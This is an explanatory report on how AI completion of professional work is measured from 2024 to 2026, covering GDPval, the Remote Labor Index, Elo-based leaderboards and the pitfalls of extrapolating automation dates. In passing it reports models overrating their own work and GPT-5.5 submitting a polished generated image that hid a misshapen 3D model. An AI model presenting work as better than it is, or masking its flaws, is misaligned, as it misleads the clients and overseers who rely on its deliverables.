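# Trends in AI completion of professional work from 2024 to 2026, and what they say about automation dates

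## What it means for AI to complete paid work, and how it is scored

AI systems now produce many of the things professionals are paid to make, including reports, spreadsheets, legal drafts, videos and 3D models. Most older tests resembled exams or coding contests. In newer tests, a system receives a client's instructions and files, works without help, and submits a finished product for grading. Scores have risen since 2024, and forecasters have extrapolated from this trend to estimate when AI could take over whole occupations.

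Two of these tests come up often. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, has 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for pay.

### Tasks, projects, jobs and occupations

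A task is a single piece of work, such as preparing a price quote for a customer. A project is a larger commission that has its own brief and may contain many tasks. One project in the Remote Labor Index calls for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of them, which took the original freelancer a reported 60 hours. The ILO (2007), the United Nations labour agency, defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are highly similar. Under the US classification system, two people with the same job title can belong to different occupations if their duties differ, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification Frequently Asked Questions*.

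The US Department of Labor also sponsors O*NET, a database of what each occupation involves. Its August 2026 release held 18,838 task statements, or about twenty for each occupation with detailed data.

O*NET's *Task Statements* gives examples from the work of engineers who fit equipment and workplaces to the people who use them. These engineers write reports on their results, but they also inspect work sites for hazards and advocate for users with designers and managers. A test on a computer can include the report but not the site visit. Patwardhan and colleagues counted such a mixed occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and similar ratings, needed no physical work. Registered nurses met that threshold and are among the 44 occupations in GDPval, so a GDPval score for nursing covers nurses' paperwork and planning, not bedside care.

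### Completing work and assisting with it

End-to-end completion means that an AI system takes a brief and its files and produces the finished deliverable for a client or manager without human help. Anything less is assistance, including cases where a person divides up the work, corrects a draft or does the hardest part alone.

A model can be useful as an assistant long before it can work unattended. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled an expert who asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it, tries again if it is poor, and does the task by hand if the model never produces a satisfactory one. In their scenarios, this could save time and money despite the failed attempts. An employer who removes the expert would have nobody to catch the failures and redo the work.

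No human helps the model in either GDPval or the index by Mazeika and colleagues, so they somewhat overstate the contrast when they treat GDPval as evidence about assistance and their own index as a measure of automation. Much of the difference is in the size and type of the work. GDPval tasks take a professional 7 hours on average and are mostly research and writing, while the freelance projects in the index average 28.9 hours and lean toward design and multimedia. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review of both tests for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected that even AI with very high scores would lead professionals to delegate and check more work, without replacing whole jobs.

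### Four kinds of score

The **win rate** is the share of tasks on which graders prefer the AI's deliverable to a professional's. For GDPval, experts from the relevant occupation rank the deliverables without knowing which came from a person, and each comparison takes them more than an hour on average. They can also declare a tie, and many published figures combine wins and ties. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham listed GPT-5.2 Pro at 60% wins and 14% ties, and GPT-5.2 on its highest reasoning setting at 50% wins and 21% ties. The gap between the two models is ten points on wins but three points on wins plus ties.

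The **automation rate** comes from the Remote Labor Index and adds an acceptance bar, the lowest quality at which a client would take the work without changes. Three evaluators each compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority judges the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The instructions don't make clear how to judge a deliverable that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but that a client would still accept.

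A **rubric score** is the share of listed requirements that a deliverable meets. Graders check each requirement separately, so grading is cheap and easy to delegate to another AI model. A stricter variant gives credit for a task only if the deliverable meets every requirement. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics but abandoned them because a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

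An **Elo rating**, a method borrowed from chess, ranks models by their results against one another. Graders see two deliverables for the same brief and pick the better one. The ratings then translate into expected results:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points implies that A wins 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 points implies odds of 10 to 1 that A wins. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, sets GPT-5.5 at 1,000 on one of its work tests and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 on another, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The Remote Labor Index sets the human professional at 1,000, so its ratings show how far a model is from human performance.

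A hypothetical case shows how these scores can differ. A company commissions a report on the market for electric delivery vans and lists 20 requirements. A new model's report meets 17 of them. It uses the market's size from the wrong year, bases a wrong forecast on that figure, and leaves out the recommendation.

- On the rubric the report scores 17/20, or 85%.
- An expert prefers a consultant's version, so the report adds nothing to the model's win rate.
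- The client cannot use the forecast and rejects the report, so it adds nothing to the automation rate either.
- Graders prefer it to an older model's report, which met 11 requirements. If both models stood at 1,000 and a win between equals moves each rating by 16 points, a common step in chess, the new model rises to 1,016 and the old one falls to 984. AI leaderboards usually fit all comparisons together instead of updating after each one, but a win still pushes a rating up.

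Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a test of 91 office tasks, each requiring a model to search through hundreds of emails, messages and documents. When the test launched in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score and the highest Elo rating, but it met every requirement on 3% of the tasks.

Rubric scores and Elo ratings can rank two models in opposite orders. On version 1.1 of the same test, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% on the rubric and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 had the higher Elo rating, 1800 to 1785, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Elo combines the rubric results with judgments of analysis and presentation, where Opus 5.5 may have made up the difference. Its 15-point lead is small. It implies a 52% chance of winning a comparison, and the *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard gives each rating a margin of about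 10 points either way.

### Percentage points and log-odds

A score that moves from 45% to 55% gains ten percentage points. So does a score that moves from 5% to 15%, although there the number of successes triples. Log-odds capture the difference. To compute them, divide successes by failures and take the natural logarithm:

- From 5% to 15%: ln(5/95) = −2.94 and ln(15/85) = −1.73, a gain of 1.21.
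- From 45% to 55%: ln(45/55) = −0.20 and ln(55/45) = 0.20, a gain of 0.40.

The same ten points therefore count about three times as much near the bottom of the scale as in the middle.

Log-odds can also rise steadily without the success rate passing 100%. Suppose a model succeeds on half of its tasks and its odds of success triple every year, which adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds. Its success rate rises to 75% after one year, 90% after two and 96.4% after three. A straight line through the first two percentages would reach 100% after two years and an impossible 125% after three. Elo ratings are log-odds in other units, with one unit of log-odds equal to about 174 points.

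### Models, generations and scaffolds

A model generation is a group of models that a developer presents as a step beyond its previous group, usually under a new whole number. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the start of its fifth generation. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, is the usual starting point for trends in professional work. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* traces OpenAI's models from GPT-4o through GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. The table lists the main public models from three developers.

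| Released | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | – | – |
| 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro |
| January–June 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| July–November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 |

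Version numbers are a poor measure of progress. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are from the same generation and were released two months apart, but Anthropic lists a gap of 116 Elo points between them on AA-Briefcase, enough for the newer model to win about two in three comparisons. Analysts therefore usually plot scores against release dates, often including only the frontier model, which is the best performer available at each date.

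Models do this work through a scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, files, a budget and a way to check its work. Both the scaffold and the prompt can affect a model's score. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 had an automation rate of 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer desktop. On GDPval, its win rate rose by five percentage points when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to render its files as images and inspect them, among other checks.

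Scaffolds have since given models more support. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, describes a set-up with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project. A separate AI critic reviews each draft as a demanding client would, and the first system revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. A published score therefore measures the combined performance of the model and its scaffold.

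### From a trend to a date

To get from scores to a date, a forecaster plots them by release date, fits a curve and finds where it crosses some high mark. If wins plus ties on accounting tasks rose from 40% to 60% in a year, a straight line would reach 95% some 21 months later. The forecaster then takes that month as the time when AI could do accountants' work. Some forecasters extend the time horizon instead, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Either way the argument needs four premises:

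1. **The series measures the same thing each time.** The tasks, graders and working conditions stay comparable from one model to the next, so that a higher score reflects a more capable system.
2. **The chosen curve continues.** Progress keeps the shape that the forecaster fitted to past scores, whether a straight line in percentage points, a straight line in log-odds or something else, until it reaches the mark.
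3. **A pass on the test means a pass in real work.** A deliverable that satisfies graders would also satisfy a client or manager under ordinary working conditions.
4. **An occupation is automated once AI passes its tasks.** Nothing in the occupation beyond those tasks still requires a person.

An error in the measurements or the curve changes the predicted date for models to pass the test. Even if that prediction is right, an accountant could still have a job if the test represents real work poorly or if the occupation involves more than its listed tasks.

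## Win rates against professionals, 2024 to 2026

Published GDPval scores cover models from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Over that period the best score rose from about one in eight tasks to more than four in five, although ties may not be counted the same way in both figures.

### How OpenAI built and graded GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including finance, healthcare, government and manufacturing. In each sector they chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, except in retail, where they chose four. Workers in these 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

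The team then recruited people from those occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to write tasks based on their own past work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced in response. In an example on Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated PDF guide to handling reservations, using one attached file that lists the steps and another that contains the screenshots. Other professionals reviewed each task, and its writer revised it between reviews.

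The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the paper's scores come from this public set. The tasks take a professional an average of 7 hours, but half the tasks in the full set take four hours or less, and the longest takes 605 hours. The average given in the paper varies from 6.7 to 9.5 hours, depending on the table and the set of tasks.

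The team collected three attempts from each model at every public task and had three experts grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts ranked unlabelled deliverables, but they could sometimes guess the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Claude, Gemini and Grok ran through their makers' own apps, while OpenAI's models had a web search tool and a code tool. Differences between companies' results therefore partly reflect the software around each model.

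### Scores by release date

The first five rows of the table come from the original paper. The GPT-5.2 rows match the wins and ties that Brand and Burnham listed in February 2026. The remaining rows come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

| Model | Released | Score | What it counts | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | Wins, by the paper's definition | Experts |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 29.1% | Wins, by the paper's definition | Experts |
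| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% | Wins, by the paper's definition | Experts |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% | Wins, by the paper's definition | Experts |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% | Wins plus ties | Experts |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | Wins plus ties (50% wins) | Experts |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74% | Wins plus ties (60% wins) | Experts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 67.3% | Wins plus ties | Not named in the results table |
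| GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | 83.0% | Wins plus ties | Not named in the results table |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Early 2026 | 80.3% | Wins plus ties | Not named in the results table |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | Wins plus ties | Not named in the results table |

The first four figures come from an analysis of how much time and money a model could save an expert. It defines the win rate as the share of tasks on which the model's deliverable is better than the professional's. But it also uses that rate as the chance that the expert can keep the model's work. An expert could keep work that only ties with the professional's, so the figures may include ties.

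Whether ties are counted matters most for the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. The gain over four months was 11 points (39% to 50%) if GPT-5's 39.0% counts wins alone, but 32 points (39.0% to 70.9%) if it includes ties. Epoch AI's chart, which uses scores from OpenAI's public leaderboard, shows GPT-5.2 at 50% by default, counting wins alone, and at 71% if the reader selects wins plus ties.

Small differences near the top of the table may not mean much. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard GPT-5.5. If OpenAI still used the 220 public tasks and each counted as one independent trial, a score of 85% could be off by about five points either way through chance alone. Repeated attempts and gradings would narrow that margin somewhat. Scores also depend on settings. More reasoning effort added up to 4.3 points for o3 and 6.1 for GPT-5, according to the conference version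 by Patwardhan and colleagues.

Models lost some of the early comparisons because of missing content or broken formatting. Graders cited these problems more often than factual errors, which they noted in only 2% to 3% of deliverables across four leading models. Telling GPT-5 to check its files eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs, and cut the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. Later models could have gained several points in win rate by fixing such faults, without any improvement in their analysis.

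### Whether the rise is linear

The paper's abstract describes frontier performance as improving "roughly linearly over time". The plot behind that claim covers only OpenAI's models on the public tasks. The team graded four of these models, and o3 and o4-mini were released on the same day, so the trend is based on three release dates.

There are too few dates to tell whether the scores rose in a straight line in percentage points or in log-odds. A straight line from GPT-4o to GPT-5 passes through about 32% in April 2025 if drawn in percentage points, and about 31% if drawn in log-odds. The actual scores that month were 29.1% and 35.2%, one below both lines and one above. A post on the forum LessWrong, *GDPval models could automate the U.S. economy by 2027*, plotted the paper's results in log-odds and offered raw percentages and two other scales as alternatives. The choice of scale hardly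 affects the fit to these early scores, but it has a large effect on any date forecast by extending the trend.

Later scores separate the two scales better. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 came out about four months apart, and all three scores include ties:

| Interval | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.2 (47.6% to 70.9%) | 23.3 | 0.99 |
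| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 (70.9% to 84.9%) | 14.0 | 0.84 |

Extending the first gain in percentage points would have predicted a score of about 94% in April 2026. Extending it in log-odds would have predicted about 87%, much closer to the actual 84.9%, though progress slowed slightly even on that scale. The paper's linear description therefore fits the scores below 50% but not the later ones. The evidence for any particular curve is still weak, because there are only three scores, from two companies' models, and the scaffolds may have changed between them.

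### What a score of 50% means

Patwardhan and colleagues treat a 50% rate of wins plus ties as parity with professionals. Strictly, parity means that a model wins as often as it loses, and a score that includes ties reaches 50% before that point. If graders declared a tie on 21% of tasks, as they did for GPT-5.2, a model with 50% wins plus ties would win 29% of comparisons and lose 50%. GPT-5.2 was well past parity, with 50% wins and 29% losses.

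Parity also reflects graders' preferences, and a grader can pick the better of two reports without deciding whether either is fit to send to a client. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". This includes the roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the experts judged the model's version better than the professional's. In most of the rest, nearly half of all ratings, they considered the work acceptable but weaker.

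GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 18% of its deliverables both lost and were unfit for use. Its win rate thus understated how often its work was usable. The experts did not rate the winning deliverables in the same way, however, so the total share of usable work is unknown. Average scores also don't show how much harm the worst mistakes would do, so a model could match a professional's win rate and still be a poor replacement if its rare failures did far more damage.

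For an expert who uses the model as an assistant, 50% has no special importance. In the simplest version of the paper's time-saving scenario, the expert allows the model only one failed attempt before doing the task by hand. The model needs only a few minutes, so the expected time is roughly:

review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task by hand

On the public tasks, review took an average of 109 minutes and the task took 404. The expert saves time if the model's win rate exceeds 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down, while GPT-5 would have made the work about 1.12 times as fast. With the same review time, a model that always won would make the expert at most 3.7 times as fast, because someone would still have to check every deliverable. The estimate leaves out the time a supervisor would normally spend checking a professional's work.

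The tasks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. Each request gives the full context, and the model submits once, with no chance to ask questions or respond to comments. In a separate experiment, the team cut the requests to 42% of their length by removing hints such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on conversations with other people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. A 50% score therefore does not mean that AI can do half of an occupation's work.

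### GDPval-AA and the limits of Elo ratings

OpenAI's launch announcements stopped featuring GDPval win rates after GPT-5.5. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported GDPval-AA ratings instead. In September, the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* included neither measure.

GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis' version of the test. Each model attempts the 220 public tasks under the same conditions, using the company's own scaffold, Stirrup, which gives it a command line and web access. An AI judge then compares the deliverables without being told which model made which, and the results are used to calculate Elo ratings. Using an AI judge avoids the cost of expert graders but adds the judge's own errors. Another weakness is that developers can train on tasks like the public ones.

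The ratings can also keep rising after models have beaten professionals on most tasks. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons with professionals, so a successor could gain at most 15.1 points on that measure. On GDPval-AA, GPT-5.6 Sol led GPT-5.5 by 254 points in July, so it would be expected to win about 81% of comparisons between the two.

However, ratings from different versions are not comparable. The first version used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 ranked first with 1428 points, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that judge with a rotating panel of models, raised the limit on working steps from 100 to 250, and set human performance at 1000 points.

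| Model | Version 1, June 2026 | Version 2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 | 1600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1769 | 1494 |

The version 1 ratings come from an archived leaderboard by Artificial Analysis, and the version 2 ratings come from OpenAI. Both models' ratings dropped by more than 270 points when the scale changed, although the gap between them stayed similar. A chart that joined the two versions would falsely show a sudden decline in AI ability.

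Version 2 rated professionals at 1000, so its ratings show how far each model is from human level. But these distances disagree with GDPval's own results. GPT-5.5's rating of 1494 implies a score of about 94% against a professional, counting ties as half a win, but OpenAI reported 84.9% even with ties counted as full wins. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 962 implies about 45%, slightly worse than a professional, whereas OpenAI reported 67.3% wins plus ties. Ties could explain the second gap only if they made up about 45% of Gemini's comparisons, more than twice GPT-5.2's share. Different graders and scaffolds are more likely causes. A forecaster would conclude from version 2 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not yet reached parity with professionals, but would probably conclude from OpenAI's figure that it had.

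The current version of GDPval-AA rates models relative to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is set at 1600, and has no human reference point. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, at 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Reasoning effort makes a larger difference. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1830 on its highest setting and 1753 on its second-highest.

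Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 266 points above the reference model, which implies that it would win about 82% of comparisons between the two. This lead doesn't show how it compares with professionals, because only differences between ratings have meaning. If the judges compare only models with one another, their verdicts are equally consistent with a professional being rated 800, below all the leading models, or 2000, above them.

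The same gap prevents a forecaster from getting an automation date from these ratings. If the trend is steady, the forecaster could estimate when a new model will beat Claude Opus 5.5 in 90% of comparisons, which takes a lead of about 382 points. But to estimate when accounting work will be automated, the forecaster would need to know what rating corresponds to accounts that a client would accept, and comparisons between models can't show that. A reliable human reference point would only partly help, because graders can prefer a deliverable that a client would still send back.

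## Acceptance rates on freelance projects, 2025 to 2026

In the Remote Labor Index, graders decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. AI systems have scored far lower on it than on GDPval. The best automation rate was 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. Some of that rise may come from the extra time, money and software the researchers gave the later systems, rather than from better models.

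### How the researchers chose and judged the projects

Mazeika and colleagues found 43 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, suitable for a test. They collected 550 past projects from 358 freelancers, discarded the incomplete or unsuitable ones, and added some from outside Upwork. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories. The largest include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture.

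The index's exclusions could bias the score in either direction. It excludes content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and desktop and back-end software because graders couldn't inspect it in a web browser. A sample that matched all of Upwork would therefore probably include more work that AI does well. But the index also excludes tutoring, project management and other work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues, so the paper warns that even a system scoring 100% might do worse than people on work outside the index. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, asked in his newsletter *Import AI 464* what will happen to online employment when the score reaches 80%. The answer depends partly on how much online work resembles these self-contained projects.

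Graders have up to 20 minutes for each comparison and took 11.4 minutes on average in the first round. If the freelancer's deliverable has minor flaws, graders must forgive similar flaws in the AI's. They stop and fail the project as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. People still do all the official grading because an AI judge passed more than twice as many of the newest models' projects as human graders did.

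Mazeika and colleagues reported that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of reliability when nearly every project fails, because two graders who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The team also ran more informative checks. They re-examined every deliverable that graders had passed, and two of the researchers regraded a sample of 50 and found no wrongly rejected work. The team expected agreement to fall as AI deliverables improved and became harder to judge.

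### Scores from October 2025 to July 2026

The scores below come from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The first entry, Manus, is an AI agent from the startup Butterfly Effect. The paper reserves 230 private projects for scoring, but the published percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, shown in the fourth column.

| System | Published | Automation rate | Projects accepted | Setup |
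|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | Manus' own software |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | By February 2026 | 3.75% | 9 | Upgraded test setup with a longer time limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 | Codex with an AI critic, up to 24 hours and $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | Claude Code with an AI critic, up to 24 hours and $50 |
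| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | Claude Code with an AI critic, up to 24 hours and $150 |

The scores up to February 2026 are compatible with no progress. The leaderboard gives no margins of error, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 1% to 5% for Manus and from 2% to 7.5% for Opus 4.6. Fable 5's interval, about 12% to 21%, is well above both. Newer models don't always score higher. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* points out that Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, behind much older systems.

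When it announced the July results, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the frontier had "more than quadrupled in under eight months". The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is more than sixfold. The eight months are the time between publication dates, and Manus produced most of its deliverables in June 2025, a year before Fable 5 came out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had five projects accepted, one fewer than Manus. A chart of the systems by release date would therefore start earlier and show almost no change over the first few months.

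The July scores also no longer measure the frontier, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 came out after those runs.

### Why Fable 5 has two scores

The Center for AI Safety initially published a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, then changed it to 15.8%. Early reports, including those from Clark and The Decoder, gave the 16.1% figure.

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 during the evaluation, so the first figure covered only 218 of the index's 240 projects, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic had released the model on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, over concerns about its cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic could not separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*.

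*AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, cited the Center as saying that the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, and that Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all of them.

These percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects:

- 35 of 218 is 16.1%, the first published score.
- 35 of 240 is 14.6%, the lower bound.
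- 38 of 240 is 15.8%, the current score.

The most likely explanation is that the Center ran the other 22 projects once access returned, and that Fable 5 passed three of them. If so, the current score covers the whole index, and the lower bound is no longer needed. Even at 14.6%, Fable 5 would have been well ahead of Opus 4.8.

### How much came from the models and how much from the setup

The test setup changed at least twice. At launch, a session on the test computer ended after one hour by default, and Brand and Burnham noted that the machines had little of the relevant software. They suspected that these first runs understated what the models could do. Before testing Opus 4.5, the team installed more programs and extended the time limit considerably.

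In July, the Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the companies' commercial coding agents. It added a tool that let the models click and type in graphical programs. Some of the systems tested at launch could already operate a desktop, but they did not run in these agents. The models could now work for up to 24 hours on each project and use a powerful graphics chip for jobs such as rendering.

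The budget also grew. At launch, a deliverable cost $2.34 to produce on average and never more than $30. In July the cap was $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text. The median project had cost $200 with a freelancer, so a Fable 5 run that used its whole budget would save a client little on a typical job.

The Center also added the critic described earlier, because models tended to overrate their own work. The Center reported that this improved results, but it gave no score for the same models without the critic.

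The cleanest way to separate the two causes would be to run an old model in the new setup. Scale Labs listed no such run in July, but Anthropic's models allow a rough estimate:

- **From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8**, the number of accepted projects rose from 10 to 20. Both the model and the setup changed.
- **From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5**, it rose from 20 to 38. The scaffold stayed the same, and only the model and the budget changed.

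If the larger budget only offset Fable 5's higher price, the second gain came from the better model, and the new setup explains at most 10 of the 28 additional projects. In log-odds, the two gains are almost equal, at 0.74 and 0.73, so by that measure the setup could explain up to half of the improvement.

This estimate could be wrong if stronger models benefit more from the setup. A weak model may not be able to fix the faults that a critic finds, however long it has. Fable 5 might have lost much of its lead in a one-hour session with no critic, in which case the setup also produced some of the second gain.

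More time and software alone did not greatly increase the number of acceptable projects. Opus 4.5 had both and completed nine projects acceptably, compared with five for Sonnet 4.5 under the original conditions. The better model probably explains part of that small difference. The effect of money is less clear, and the Center said it planned to study that.

### What improved and what still fell short

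Many of the first deliverables had obvious faults. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%, such as a house that looked different in each view. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

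The examples that the Center for AI Safety published in July came closer to professional work. In one, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut (pointed oval) stone instead of the original rectangular one. The client needed a 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that held the stone were crude and rounded, and the Center considered the design unprofessional.

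Another client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The newer models drew more accurate plans and built more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5 did best. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom that it had made with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, which a client who saw only the picture might not have noticed until somebody tried to use the model.

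The Center also showed a Fable 5 animation for a tree-care company and judged that none of the model's three deliverables would pass as finished work. The automation rate counts the ring with crude prongs the same as an empty file, so it can miss a lot of improvement in work that still fails. But three chosen examples can't show how many of Fable 5's other failures were near misses.

### Why the index starts near zero while GDPval nears parity

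OpenAI tested three of its models on GDPval that also have scores on the index:

| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The two tests use different reasoning settings and scaffolds, and GPT-5's GDPval score may exclude ties. But these differences are far too small to explain gaps of 37 to 79 percentage points.

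The type of work probably matters most. GDPval deliverables are mostly text and Office files, which models can write and check through code. The index covers 72 file types, by 新智元's count, including 3D models, technical drawings, music and video. To check such work, a model has to look at a shape from several sides or watch a whole animation. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the early failures to models that could not check their work and fix the mistakes.

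The test computers ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so models had to use free alternatives that Brand and Burnham considered less capable. At launch, the command-line setup also steered models toward Google's Veo 3 for video. Veo often garbled on-screen text, and these errors counted against the model being tested.

The acceptance standard is stricter than a simple preference, but it probably explains less of the gap, because the index and the later GDPval scores both count a tie with the professional as a success, and a truncated video or corrupt file would fail under either set of rules. The standard matters more for projects with many parts. In the earbuds project, for example, a client could reject the whole commission because one of the five animations was unusable, even if the rest of the work was good.

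Brand and Burnham also pointed out that the index's projects take people longer. That explanation looks weaker after the July results, in which models did no worse on longer projects than on shorter ones.

The low starting point also makes progress on the index look slower than it was. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the GDPval score rose by 46 percentage points, while the automation rate on the index rose by less than 5. The gains were much closer in log-odds, at most 2.2 on GDPval and about 1.4 on the index, although GPT-5.5's better setup may account for some of the gain on the index.

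## Why older work tests are nearly solved while newer ones show low scores

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 98% of the office tasks in WorkBench, a test from 2024. Five months later, the best model on a new test called GDPx scored 12%. The score was lower because GDPx looked for tasks that the newest models usually fail, not because models had become worse.

Most tests go through the same cycle. Their builders avoid work that current models already do well, so the first scores are low. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excluded content writing. Scores then climb as developers release better models. Eventually the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes them, which is called saturation. Someone then publishes a harder test, and scores start low again. Artificial Analysis now lists 14 of the tests it has used as "legacy" evaluations.

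### WorkBench, 2023 to 2026

WorkBench has 690 short tasks in a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox, customer records, a project board and website statistics. In one task, the model has to check whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, book a meeting. A program then compares the office's records with the correct result, so grading needs no human or AI judge.

Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, ran 24 models on a corrected version of the test, all with the same scaffold. Four of them show the trend:

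| Model | Released | Tasks completed | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 31.3% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 69.0% | 37.7 | 1.59 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 84.3% | 15.3 | 0.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 97.7% | 13.4 | 2.07 |

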